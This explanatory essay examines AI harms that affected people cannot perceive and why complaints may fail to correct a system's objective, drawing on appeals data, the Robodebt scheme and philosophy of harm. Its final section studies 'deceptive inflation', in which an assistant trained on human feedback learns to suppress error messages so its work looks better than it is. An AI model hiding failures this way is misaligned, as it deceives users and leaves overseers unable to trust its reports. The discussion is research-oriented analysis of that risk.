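# AI harms that people cannot perceive, and what they mean for contestation

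## What must happen before a complaint can correct an AI system's objective?

Contestation is when people affected by an AI system's decision or conduct challenge it in order to change it. For example, a loan applicant might ask a bank to review an automated refusal, or a patient might appeal when an insurer's software denies a treatment. Designers cannot foresee every way a system will go wrong, and the people it affects are often the first to find out, so their objections can help correct it.

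A complaint can correct an AI system's objective only if somebody first notices the harm. An imperceptible harm, one that no affected person can detect unaided in time to object, draws no complaint, so its cause stays in place. If AI systems take on more work that people cannot judge for themselves, these harms may make up a growing share of the serious ones. How much that would matter depends on what complaints achieve when people can perceive the harm, which is less than one might hope.

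### A benefits model and one complaint

An AI system's objective is the goal that its designers give it or that it acquires in training. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they choose a measurable substitute. An objective is misspecified if it leaves out or distorts something that the designers or the people affected care about.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to pay a disability allowance to everyone who qualifies under the law. It has no record of who truly qualified in the past, only fifteen years of caseworkers' decisions. It therefore trains a model to predict whether a caseworker would have refused an application, and automatically refuses those with a high predicted probability. If caseworkers tended to turn away people whose illness comes and goes, because applicants must describe a typical week on the form and these people do not have one, the model will reproduce that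 pattern. Tests on old files will not expose the fault, since those files contain the same refusals, and the model will look accurate. Real systems have failed in similar ways. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, mention models that used health costs as a substitute for health needs, and others in which individual pupils' assessments were based on their school's past results.

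Now the model refuses a woman with relapsing multiple sclerosis. Six things have to happen before her complaint can correct the objective.

1. She notices the effect. A refusal letter makes this easy. It would be harder if the model had moved her file to the back of a queue, or set her payment a little too low.
2. She judges it wrong. For this she needs some idea of what the law grants her. Plenty of people would assume that the letter is right.
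3. She traces it to the system. If she thinks that she filled in the form badly, she will apply again and complain to nobody.
4. She contests it, before the deadline and at some cost in time and energy.
5. Someone with the authority to do so reverses the decision.
6. The agency uses the reversal to change the objective. Someone asks why the model refused her, finds that it learned from bad refusals, and has it retrained on something better. Otherwise the next applicant with the same illness gets the same letter.

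Contestability by design means building a system so that the people it affects can challenge it effectively. For this agency, that would mean a letter that discloses the model's role and the data behind the refusal, a reviewer who can overrule the model, and a way to send overruled cases back to the people who train it.

Let p₁ to p₆ be the probabilities that a complaint gets past each of the six steps, given that it has reached that step. The chance that one person's experience leads to a corrected objective is then the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆. If each step lets through 70 per cent of complaints, about 12 per cent get through all six. But the agency does not need every complaint. If the model wrongly refuses ten thousand people and each has a one in a thousand chance of getting all the way through, about ten of them should do so, and one good investigation might be enough. A large number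 of affected people can therefore make up for small probabilities, but not for a probability of zero. Where nobody can notice the effect, p₁ is zero for everyone, and improving the appeals office does not help.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the first part of this sequence into three transformations. In naming, a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. In blaming, she attributes the injury to the fault of another person or an institution. In claiming, she takes the grievance to the person or institution she blames and asks for a remedy. In this account, a dispute begins when the other side rejects the claim, and delay counts as rejection if the claimant interprets it as resistance.

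Naming matches the first of the six steps and overlaps with the second. Judging a refusal to be wrong, not just unwelcome, is already partly blaming, because a grievance in this scheme involves a broken norm. Tracing the refusal to the model is blaming in the full sense, and contesting it is claiming. The scheme was meant to explain where disputes come from, so it mostly leaves out reversing the refusal and changing the rule.

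The most important stage here comes before naming, and Felstiner and his co-authors called it the "unperceived injurious experience". Their example is a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where some people have developed cancer and some of those do not know that they are ill. They also describe house buyers injured by unfair loan contracts, whom a researcher could identify by reading the contracts. A buyer might have spotted the unfair clause by reading her contract closely or showing it to a friend, so her harm is unnoticed, meaning that she could have detected it but did not. An early tumour that causes no symptoms is instead imperceptible to the person who has it until a doctor runs a test.

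Felstiner and colleagues held that most of the attrition happens before anyone complains to the party responsible, and suggested that naming, or recognising that one has been injured, "may be the critical transformation". They acknowledged that this is hard to study. To learn why some shipyard workers realise that they have asbestosis and others do not, a researcher must tell the unaware sick from the healthy, and asking about symptoms is likely to change what the workers perceive. Someone must also decide what counts as an injury, which is a philosophical question when nobody ever feels the harm. Felstiner and colleagues also warned that legal aid and small claims courts help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. If the ability to do so is unequally spread, easier access at the later stages may widen the gap.

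### What evidence can overturn a decision

If the applicant gets as far as an appeal, she needs grounds for it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations of a model's output do not supply them, although much of the research on explainable AI assumes that an explanation will.

Their argument depends on distinguishing three decisions. The normatively correct decision matches the fact the decision maker is trying to establish, here whether the applicant qualifies. Nobody can observe that fact directly, so the agency relies on features such as diagnosis and work history. The epistemically correct decision is the one those features warrant. It is a refusal if the true probability that she does not qualify, given her features, exceeds a threshold τ that the agency has accepted. The actual decision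 applies the same threshold to the model's estimate of that probability, computed from the features on file. Both the estimate and the file may be wrong. An appellant has good grounds if she can show that the actual decision differs from either of the other two.

She might learn from a typical explanation that the model would have approved her claim if she had reported one more good day a month. More good days should not strengthen a disability claim, so this proves that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like hers. But most models make mistakes somewhere, and the refusal in her own case could still be correct.

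The three authors identify three kinds of evidence that do better:

- Incorrect feature values. The agency has recorded the wrong diagnosis, and the right one would flip the result. To find this out she needs to see her data and to try the model with corrected inputs.
- Predictive multiplicity. The agency could have trained many equally accurate models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as a random seed. If 70 out of 100 would refuse her and 30 would approve, then at least 30 are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. The chance that the agency happened to pick a wrong one is therefore at least 30 per cent.
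- Overruling evidence. Her neurologist writes a letter about something that the form never asked, and a decision that took the letter into account would go the other way.

Freiesleben and colleagues measure decisions against the decision maker's own aims and deliberately exclude objections to biased training data. That exclusion matters a great deal for the benefits model, because a hundred models trained on the same refusals would share the caseworkers' habit and agree with one another, so multiplicity would reveal nothing. Correcting her file does not help if the file is accurate. The neurologist's letter might well win her the allowance, but as an exception that leaves the objective unchanged. Evidence can therefore be good enough for the fifth step without showing what to do at the sixth.

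According to Huang and Grote, developers and the authorities that use a model have the burden of showing that it is reliable overall, while the person who receives a decision has to detect any error in it. They propose letting people query a model a limited number of times with inputs of their own choosing. This would help people who already suspect a mistake, but others would have no reason to start querying.

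### How many complaints get lost

Data on American health insurance give a rough idea of the losses at the fourth and fifth steps. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed. Appeals therefore changed about nine in every hundred denials. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data do not separate those decisions from the rest.

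Appealed cases are not a random sample of denials, so the figures do not show that four in five denials are wrong. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong and the paperwork is ready, which would make the remaining denials sounder than the appealed ones. But patients with excellent cases may also fail to appeal because they are very ill or their doctors have no staff to spare. A reversal also does not always mean that the denial was an error, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked the right documents.

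The breakdowns show that results depend heavily on who appeals. The last three rows of the table come from traditional Medicare, the government-run form, which requires approval for only a few services.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% |
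| Hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Medical equipment and supplies, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% |

If people always appealed their strongest cases first, low appeal rates would go with high success rates. The comparison between medical equipment and ambulance transport fits that pattern. Kaiser does not, because it had one of the lowest appeal rates and the lowest success rate of the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compared. No single correction can therefore convert the success rate of appeals into the share of all denials that were wrong. If each overturned denial counts as a mistake and each upheld one as sound, that share for Medicare Advantage could lie anywhere from 9 per cent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98 per cent, if every one was wrong. Someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the unappealed denials to narrow that range.

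These are also favourable conditions for contestation. Patients receive a dated denial letter, and a doctor has already judged that they need the treatment, so they do not have to spot a possible error on their own. Yet nearly nine in ten denials were not appealed. Some of those patients presumably found another treatment or submitted a better request. Still, the lack of an appeal is weak evidence that a decision was right, even when patients know about the decision.

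### When winning does not change the rule

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare, is a well-documented failure of the sixth step. It ran from 2015 to 2020 and was automated, but it involved no machine learning. The scheme took a person's income for a period from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in half a year of work and claims benefits, with no income, for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she truthfully reported nothing. Unless people in her position could show otherwise, the department raised a debt against them, usually with a 10 per cent "recovery fee" on top.

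The law did not allow averaging except as a last resort in very rare circumstances. Many people argued this and won. Justice Kyrou (2024) recounts the findings of the royal commission that investigated the scheme in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it. In March 2017 one tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, held the method unlawful. The department did not appeal, kept averaging, and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so other recipients had no way of learning that the argument had succeeded. In May 2018 someone in the department advised against challenging one adverse decision because a challenge would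 put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

Information also failed to circulate within the government. According to Kyrou, nobody told the head of the department about the adverse rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted in testimony that she had never read the 2017 finding.

Individual wins did not by themselves change the rule. They may even have helped to preserve it, since each quiet reversal left one fewer person with a motive to go further. The rule changed because of publicity and the prospect of a court judgment. Carney lost his place on the tribunal in September 2017 and published an article against the scheme in 2018. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the article and another tribunal decision led the Department of Social Services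 to ask outside lawyers for advice. Their draft, in August 2018, found averaging impermissible, and officials left it unfinished. Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. The government tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging in both cases, according to a summary of the commission's report circulated by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023). But the litigation forced the government to seek the opinion of the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. On 19 November 2019, thirty-two months after Carney's first decision, the minister announced that debts would no longer rest on averaging alone.

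Contestation did work in the end in Robodebt, and the delay came from officials who resisted it, which limits what the case proves about AI. But the case shows that an institution can choose to reverse individual decisions for years without correcting the rule behind them. The objectors also had a lot in their favour. They had a letter that named a sum of money, and anyone could explain the mistake with simple arithmetic. Even then, about 60 per cent of the people in the scheme's first trials did not respond when the department tried to contact them.

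The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several changes to fix the sixth step. The agency that runs welfare payments should identify tribunal cases that raise serious legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor should publish its significant decisions on social security. Kyrou thought the legislation that followed would have exposed the problem by March 2017. Because these measures still depend on complaints, they differ from two other recommendations, that the government open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts and that it consider having a body audit such decisions.

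### Rights, and what they are for

European law gives people some of what the welfare recipients lacked. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, as it might for a welfare agency, the statute must supply the safeguards. Freiesleben and his co-authors think that the GDPR arguably entitles people to all three of their kinds of evidence, though courts have yet to settle this reading. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most "high-risk" systems, including those that judge eligibility for public benefits. If such a decision seriously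 affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

A person invokes either of these rights after learning of a decision and coming to object to it. Neither article requires anyone to revise a model when an appeal succeeds.

People defend such rights for two reasons. The first is that contestation corrects errors, which makes an objection valuable for the information it carries. The second is that contestation protects people from unaccountable power. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known version of this second reason in *Republicanism* (1997). He holds that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that someone never does, so a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. Public power does not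 make citizens unfree in this way when they can effectively contest its decisions. An applicant whom the agency rightly refuses therefore still has a claim to a hearing.

A substitute for missing objections might satisfy the first reason but not the second. Suppose an auditor finds and fixes the flaw in the benefits model before anybody complains. The error is gone, but the applicants are treated well only because the auditor was diligent. If the auditor had missed the flaw, they could have done nothing about it.

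The argument about imperceptible harm applies mainly to correcting errors. A system makes a consequential error when it departs from what it should have done and this leaves someone materially worse off. The hidden share is the fraction of the remaining consequential errors that no affected person can detect. It can rise even while the total number of errors falls.

1. Contestation can correct an AI system's objective only by way of errors that at least one affected person notices and recognises as errors.
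2. Recognising an error takes evaluative ability, meaning the ability to tell, with the time and tools available, whether an AI system's output or conduct is good or bad.
3. As AI systems become more capable, more of their work will exceed the evaluative ability of the people it affects, and some of the consequential errors in that work will be imperceptible to them.
4. Developers will remove the errors that people object to faster than the errors that nobody can detect.
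5. The hidden share will therefore rise.
6. Other means, such as AI assistance, studies of whole populations and limits on what AI may do, will not find or prevent enough of the hidden errors to make up for the missing objections.
7. A growing share of serious AI errors will therefore go uncorrected, and an absence of complaints will become steadily weaker evidence that a system's objective is right.

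## Can people be harmed by something they will never notice?

Some people doubt that imperceptible harm exists. If an error never causes anyone pain, trouble or regret, they may wonder in what sense it has harmed anybody, and why it should matter that nobody objects.

Philosophers usually define a harmful event as one that leaves a person worse off, over her life as a whole, than she would have been without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing whether death harms the person who dies, gives a similar approximation, that an event harms a person if it ensures that she lacks some good she would otherwise have had. It also gives the counterexample that a person without Superman's powers cannot leap over tall buildings, but it would be silly to call that a harm.

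Judging whether an act harmed someone requires a comparison, and it is hard to choose the right one. The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks that an act is only ever better than some alternatives and worse than others, so strictly speaking no act harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard account against him. Suppose a chatbot gives a diabetic worse advice than a specialist would, but better advice than she would have found alone. It has harmed her compared with the specialist's advice, but helped her compared with what she would have found alone. For consequential errors, the comparison is with what the system should have done. People can still disagree about how good the chatbot's advice should have been, but they won't expect it to have done the impossible.

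### Betrayal, contentment and theories of well-being

The definition does not mention feelings, so whether a harm can go unfelt depends on what makes a life go well. There are three main views. Hedonists hold that only the quality of a person's experiences counts. Preference theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as she wants it. Objective theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

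Nagel's *Death* (1970) argues against the common remark that what you don't know can't hurt you. Taken literally, the remark implies that a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, as long as he never finds out. The usual defence is that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel points out that we can explain this suffering if betrayal is bad in itself, but that it is hard to explain if nothing bad had happened to the man before he found out.

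A preference theorist can agree with Nagel, because the man wanted loyal friends and not just the belief that he had them. An objective theorist who counts real friendship as a good can agree too. A hedonist might reply that people dread betrayal because it usually has painful results, and that the friends wronged the man without harming him. The podcast Mortality Matters questions whether anyone can wrong a person without harming him, and suggests as a compromise that a harm need not be felt but must be possible to feel in principle. The betrayed man could have found out, so the betrayal would still count as a harm.

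Hedonists can also accept many harms that nobody notices. Suppose a model wrongly rejects a man for a training course, and he spends thirty years in a job he finds tolerable instead of one he would have loved. Hedonists would count him as worse off because he has had less enjoyment than he would have had, though he never feels the difference. They deny only that something can harm a person if her experience would have been the same without it. The argument about AI errors therefore does not depend on rejecting hedonism.

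The choice of theory matters more when the event changes the victim's own desires. Nagel imagined an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant, with a custodian who satisfies all his remaining wishes. The man does not mind his condition, but Nagel still thought it a catastrophe for him, compared with the person he was and the person he could be now. A preference theorist who counts only present desires will find nothing wrong, and a hedonist would have to ask which life contains more pleasure. An objective theorist can explain the harm most easily, but has to defend a list of goods to people who may not want them. That is awkward if an AI developer writes the list and the contented people are its users.

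### Can many unnoticed effects add up to a wrong?

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considered harms made up of effects that are each too small for anyone to feel. In his "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought that they act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days.

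One explanation is that each torturer adds a little pain to each of a thousand people, which makes a large total. This requires that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit supported this with another example, in which a thousand people each have a pint of water to share among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If thirst cannot ease without the drinker noticing, no pint after the hundredth relieves anyone, so men who have drunk a full pint would be as thirsty as men who have drunk a tenth of one, which is absurd. The reasoning also assumes that "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. Parfit kept that assumption and concluded that there are imperceptible harms and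 benefits.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, accepted that some parts of well-being might come in imperceptible amounts but found it hard to believe that pain does. He argued that the case is impossible as Parfit described it. If the victim is asked after every turn whether he is in pain, he says no when no switches have been turned and yes when all thousand have, so his answer must change at some turn. Kagan inferred that this turn feels different from the one before. Each torturer therefore runs some risk of causing a noticeable increase in pain, and that risk is enough to condemn what he does.

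Julia Nefsky replied that the inference fails. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) presents her objection by imagining that the victim is asked at each turn whether it feels just like the last one and whether he is in pain. He can truthfully answer yes to the first question every time, even at the turn where his answer to the second changes from no to yes. Similarly, someone watching a green patch fade into orange by steps too fine to tell apart will notice at some point that it is no longer green, but cannot say which step made the difference. "Feels the same as" is not transitive, so a thousand steps that each feel the same as the last can still end in agony.

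Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that it may be one nobody can perceive. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold may not matter. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, rejects the idea that only perceptible differences matter. A man might be so bad at introspection that he reports the same pain even after it has risen considerably, but he would still be in more pain. This seems right, and it makes Parfit's unnoticed pains less mysterious, because being in pain is different from comparing two pains accurately.

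Parfit also argued that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, an explanation that does not depend on imperceptible pain. Nefsky (2015) objected in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a torturer could deny belonging to the group, since his own turn changed nothing. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, Parfit had already given up the appeal to what groups do, writing that "the mistake was mine".

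All of these philosophers accept that the victim suffers and that the thousand turns together cause the suffering. They disagree about what is wrong with any one turn, so their dispute is less of an obstacle for AI than for problems such as climate change, where millions of people each contribute a little. A company whose model affects the same user a thousand times is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, because it makes all the turns itself. The problem is harder when many companies' systems each add a little to the same result.

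It also matters whether small effects fall on one person or are spread over many. Parfit described commuters who each save some time by driving but delay a thousand others by two seconds. A program that wasted two seconds for each of a million people would waste about 23 days in total, but none of them would be materially worse off, so this would not be a consequential error. Parfit thought people should still care about such totals. He wrote that the claim "we cannot have harmed others if there is no one with a complaint" is plausible in small communities, but it fails once people can have small effects on millions of strangers.

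### Harms that need an instrument

A person may be able to measure a change she cannot feel. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses Kagan's distinction between an underlying quantity and the outcome that matters morally, such as the water in a cart and the suffering of the thirsty men who share it. Spiekermann imagines torture victims watching a very precise voltmeter. They feel no change when someone turns the switch, but they see the reading rise and can work out that more turns will hurt.

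Real people have been harmed without noticing it. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) begins with the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which killed people and made others ill, but also had "allegedly imperceptible, painless, but slightly harmful effects" on many more. The sociologist Ulrich Beck thought such hazards were typical of modern life. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, he argued that people could often see or smell the dangers of earlier times, but cannot perceive radiation or toxins in food. He argued that because people need theories, measurements and experts to detect such dangers, they lose some of their ability to judge their own situation.

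Beck's point applies only partly to AI. A Geiger counter detects radiation even if the person holding it doesn't understand physics. No comparable instrument detects bad advice or an unfair ranking, because someone must first decide what the right advice or ranking would have been.

*Faceless harms*, by the criminologist Mark Wood (2026), defines faceless harms as injuries to a person's lifetime well-being that she never consciously experiences. Wood's examples include the damage to someone's reputation from doxxing, which means publishing her private details online, and the opportunities people lose when algorithms sort them into groups that receive different treatment. He thinks that criminologists and other scholars of social harm have an "experiential bias" towards injuries that victims feel. Victims of faceless harms often do not seek help or organise, because they do not recognise the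 harm. Faceless harms only partly overlap with imperceptible ones, since victims could have discovered some faceless harms by checking, and people do feel some imperceptible harms.

### Five ways a harm escapes its victim

The following cases are invented, though the first is of the kind Wood describes.

1. The victim never sees the alternative she lost. A recruitment platform ranks a nurse low because she once took three years off work, and a hospital that would have hired her never looks at her profile. She receives no rejection, because she never applied.
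2. Only a probability changes. An AI system that advises doctors on painkillers favours a drug that raises a patient's yearly risk of a heart attack from 4 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. If a million patients take it for a year, about 500 of them will have heart attacks instead of 400. None of the 500 can tell whether she would have had one anyway.
3. The change is too slow. A man talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and the conversations get a minute longer each week. After three years they take up more than two and a half hours, and he has stopped seeing his friends. No evening was noticeably different from the one before.
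4. Recognising the harm takes expertise. A woman has an AI system draft her will. It covers her house and savings but leaves out the usual clause about everything else. She later buys some land, and when she dies it goes to a brother she disliked and not to her partner. A lawyer would have spotted the gap in minutes.
5. The victim's own standard of judgement has shifted. A student practises essays with an AI tutor that praises fluent summaries and discourages unusual arguments. After two years she believes that a fluent summary is what good thinking looks like, and by that standard she is doing very well.

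The five cases differ in how far anyone gets through the first three steps of a complaint: noticing an effect, judging it to be wrong, and tracing it to the system.

| Victim | Feels an effect? | Sees that it is bad? | Traces it to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | No | No | No |
| Heart attack patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot user | Yes, gradually | Perhaps, once he is lonely | Unlikely, since the chatbot is good company |
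| Partner of the woman with the will | Only after her death | Yes, by then | Yes, by then |
| Student | Yes | No | She gives the tutor credit for her progress |

These differences affect what would help each person. The nurse needs to know how the platform ranked her and which jobs she missed. The student already has all the information she needs, but she would have to judge it as someone whose standards the tutor had not shaped. Telling the patient more about her own heart attack would not help her.

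### Is every serious harm felt in the end?

A sceptic could accept these cases and still think the problem is small. On this view, serious harms make people fall ill, lose money or die early, and sooner or later somebody feels the effects, so any harm that nobody ever felt would have to be slight.

The sceptic is right that many of the harms most worth preventing eventually hurt someone, but people can feel the effect of an error without detecting the error. All 500 patients feel their heart attacks. The 100 who had one because of the drug feel the same pain as the other 400, so they can't learn anything from the pain about the AI system's advice.

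People can also suffer large losses without feeling them. If the hospital job would have paid the nurse £6,000 a year more, she has lost £120,000 over twenty years, which is serious by any ordinary standard. Yet she might be content with the job she has, and she never feels the missing money because she never had it.

Even when people feel a harm and trace it correctly, they may do so too late. The woman's partner knows what went wrong with the will, but she can no longer sign a new one. Meanwhile, other people have been using the same system. If it drafts 100,000 wills a year and 1% of them have the same gap, which usually comes to light ten years after signing, people will have signed about 10,000 defective wills before many complaints arrive.

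The sceptic's case is stronger when the harm takes expertise to recognise. Among so many users there will be some lawyers, and one of them may read her own will, find the gap and complain early enough to help everyone else. But a cardiologist who took the painkiller and had one of the 500 heart attacks could not tell from her own case that the drug caused it, any more than the other patients could. She would have to compare large numbers of people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

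## Why might errors move out of human sight as AI becomes more capable?

The hidden share is the proportion of remaining errors that nobody affected can detect, and it could rise in two ways. Developers may fix the errors that people complain about and leave the rest, which would raise the hidden share even if the system never became more capable. A more capable system may also make errors that are harder to see.

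### The harm that remains

Take every error that a system might make in a year. For each one, let q be the probability that it happens and s its severity, meaning the total loss to everyone it affects. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that at least one affected person notices the error and recognises it as an error. Let f be the chance that somebody fixes a detected error in time to prevent the loss. Then, adding up over all the errors:

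Remaining harm = Σ q × s × (1 − d × f)

If an error has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would cause a loss of £10,000, its expected loss is £5,000 before any detection or repair. With an 80 per cent chance that people detect it (d) and a 50 per cent chance that the developer then fixes it (f), it contributes £3,000 to the sum. If the developer fixed everything that people detected, the contribution would fall to £1,000. If nobody could detect the error, the contribution would be £5,000 however good the developer was at fixing errors. In Robodebt, by contrast, plenty of people detected the error, but f stayed close to zero for years.

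If each of n people independently has a chance c of recognising the error, the chance d that at least one of them recognises it is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. With 5,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance each, d is over 99 per cent. If none of them has the knowledge needed to recognise the error, d is zero.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 equally severe errors, and affected people can detect 700 of them. The developer works through the complaints in three rounds, each fixing half of the remaining detectable errors.

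| | Detectable errors | Hidden errors | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| After one round | 350 | 300 | 46% |
| After two rounds | 175 | 300 | 63% |
| After three rounds | about 88 | 300 | 77% |

The system has gained no capability, yet it is much safer because it makes 61 per cent fewer errors. A rising share of hidden errors is therefore not necessarily bad news. But if complaints fall in proportion to detectable errors, they have dropped by almost 88 per cent, and a developer who judged the system by its complaints would overestimate the improvement. After a few more rounds, the developer would receive almost no complaints, while 300 errors remained.

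The example assumes that fixing a visible error never fixes a hidden one, which is too pessimistic for some systems. In the benefits model, an investigation that began with one woman's refusal might also find people whom the model had underpaid without their noticing. If each round also removed a fifth of the hidden errors, about 154 would be left and the hidden share would be 64 per cent. The hidden share rises as long as developers fix visible errors at a faster rate than hidden ones.

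Suppose instead that the developer replaces the original system with a better one, which makes 200 errors in the same amount of work, 160 of them hidden. The hidden share is now 80 per cent, the highest yet, but the number of hidden errors has dropped from 300 to 160. Hidden harm grows only if the average hidden error becomes more than 1.875 times as severe (300 ÷ 160). A growing hidden share therefore doesn't show that hidden harm is growing without a separate argument about severity.

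### What an incomplete objective sacrifices

The examples start from a given mix of visible and hidden errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a reason why harm might be concentrated in particular areas. In its mathematical model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

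They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on one the objective includes, and score higher, so its state would not be final. This need not be a disaster, because the person may care little about what she left out. A second theorem gives conditions under which it is one. Roughly, if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

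Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the four squares at or below 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Optimisation at first raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the objective can still be increased, so the system continues until revenue and quality are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. A weaker optimiser might have reached its limit near the best point,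 so capability can make an incomplete objective more harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the person can avoid this by regularly updating the objective. Each time, she looks at the state of the world and tells the system to work on whatever now matters most to her. Each step then makes her better off, provided that the system wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for her to react. Complaints could supply such updates, but people who use a website do not see the whole state of the world, as the person in the model does at every update.

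Suppose users notice when content becomes monotonous but cannot perceive their community's decline. They complain, and the designers add diversity to the objective. The system now settles with revenue, quality and diversity at about 5.8 each and well-being still at zero. The complaints helped, raising the total from 14.1 to 17.3. The remaining gap to the best possible total of 20 comes entirely from the loss of community well-being, which nobody can see.

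The theorems are about attributes that an objective omits, and people may be able to see some of those. Applying the theorems to hidden harm assumes that what designers find hard to measure is often hard for users to notice too. That seems likely for community well-being and less likely for the noise of a delivery drone.

### Training on what people can see

Training on human feedback teaches an AI system to produce outputs that human judges, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this training when the judges see only part of what the system did. It assumes that a judge uses what she can see to form a belief about what happened, and prefers whichever of two attempts seems better given that belief. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it teaches the system to do what looks best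 to her.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt succeeds half the time. To the user, a success is worth 10, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error message is worth −6, and a failure with the message suppressed is worth −8 because she finds out late. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75 per cent chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −2.

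| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the user's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 2 | 2 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1 | 4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −2 |

Training on her judgements would produce an assistant that hides its errors. She could prevent this by being more suspicious of empty logs, but in this example she would have to think an empty log more than 75 per cent likely to conceal a failure.

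Lang and colleagues defined two ways such training can go wrong, both of which compare the trained system with the one that would truly be best. The overestimation error is how much a judge overrates what happened, and the underestimation error is how much she underrates it.

- In deceptive inflation, the trained system has a higher average overestimation error than the best system and also looks better to the judge. The assistant that hides its errors is a case of this, because the user overrates it by 3 on average.
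- In overjustification, the trained system has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse. Suppose that a successful installation leaves no message, and the user, unsure whether anything happened, values the silence at 5 when it is really worth 10. An assistant that instead prints a long log, which costs her 3 to read, delivers only 7 but looks better than the silent one.

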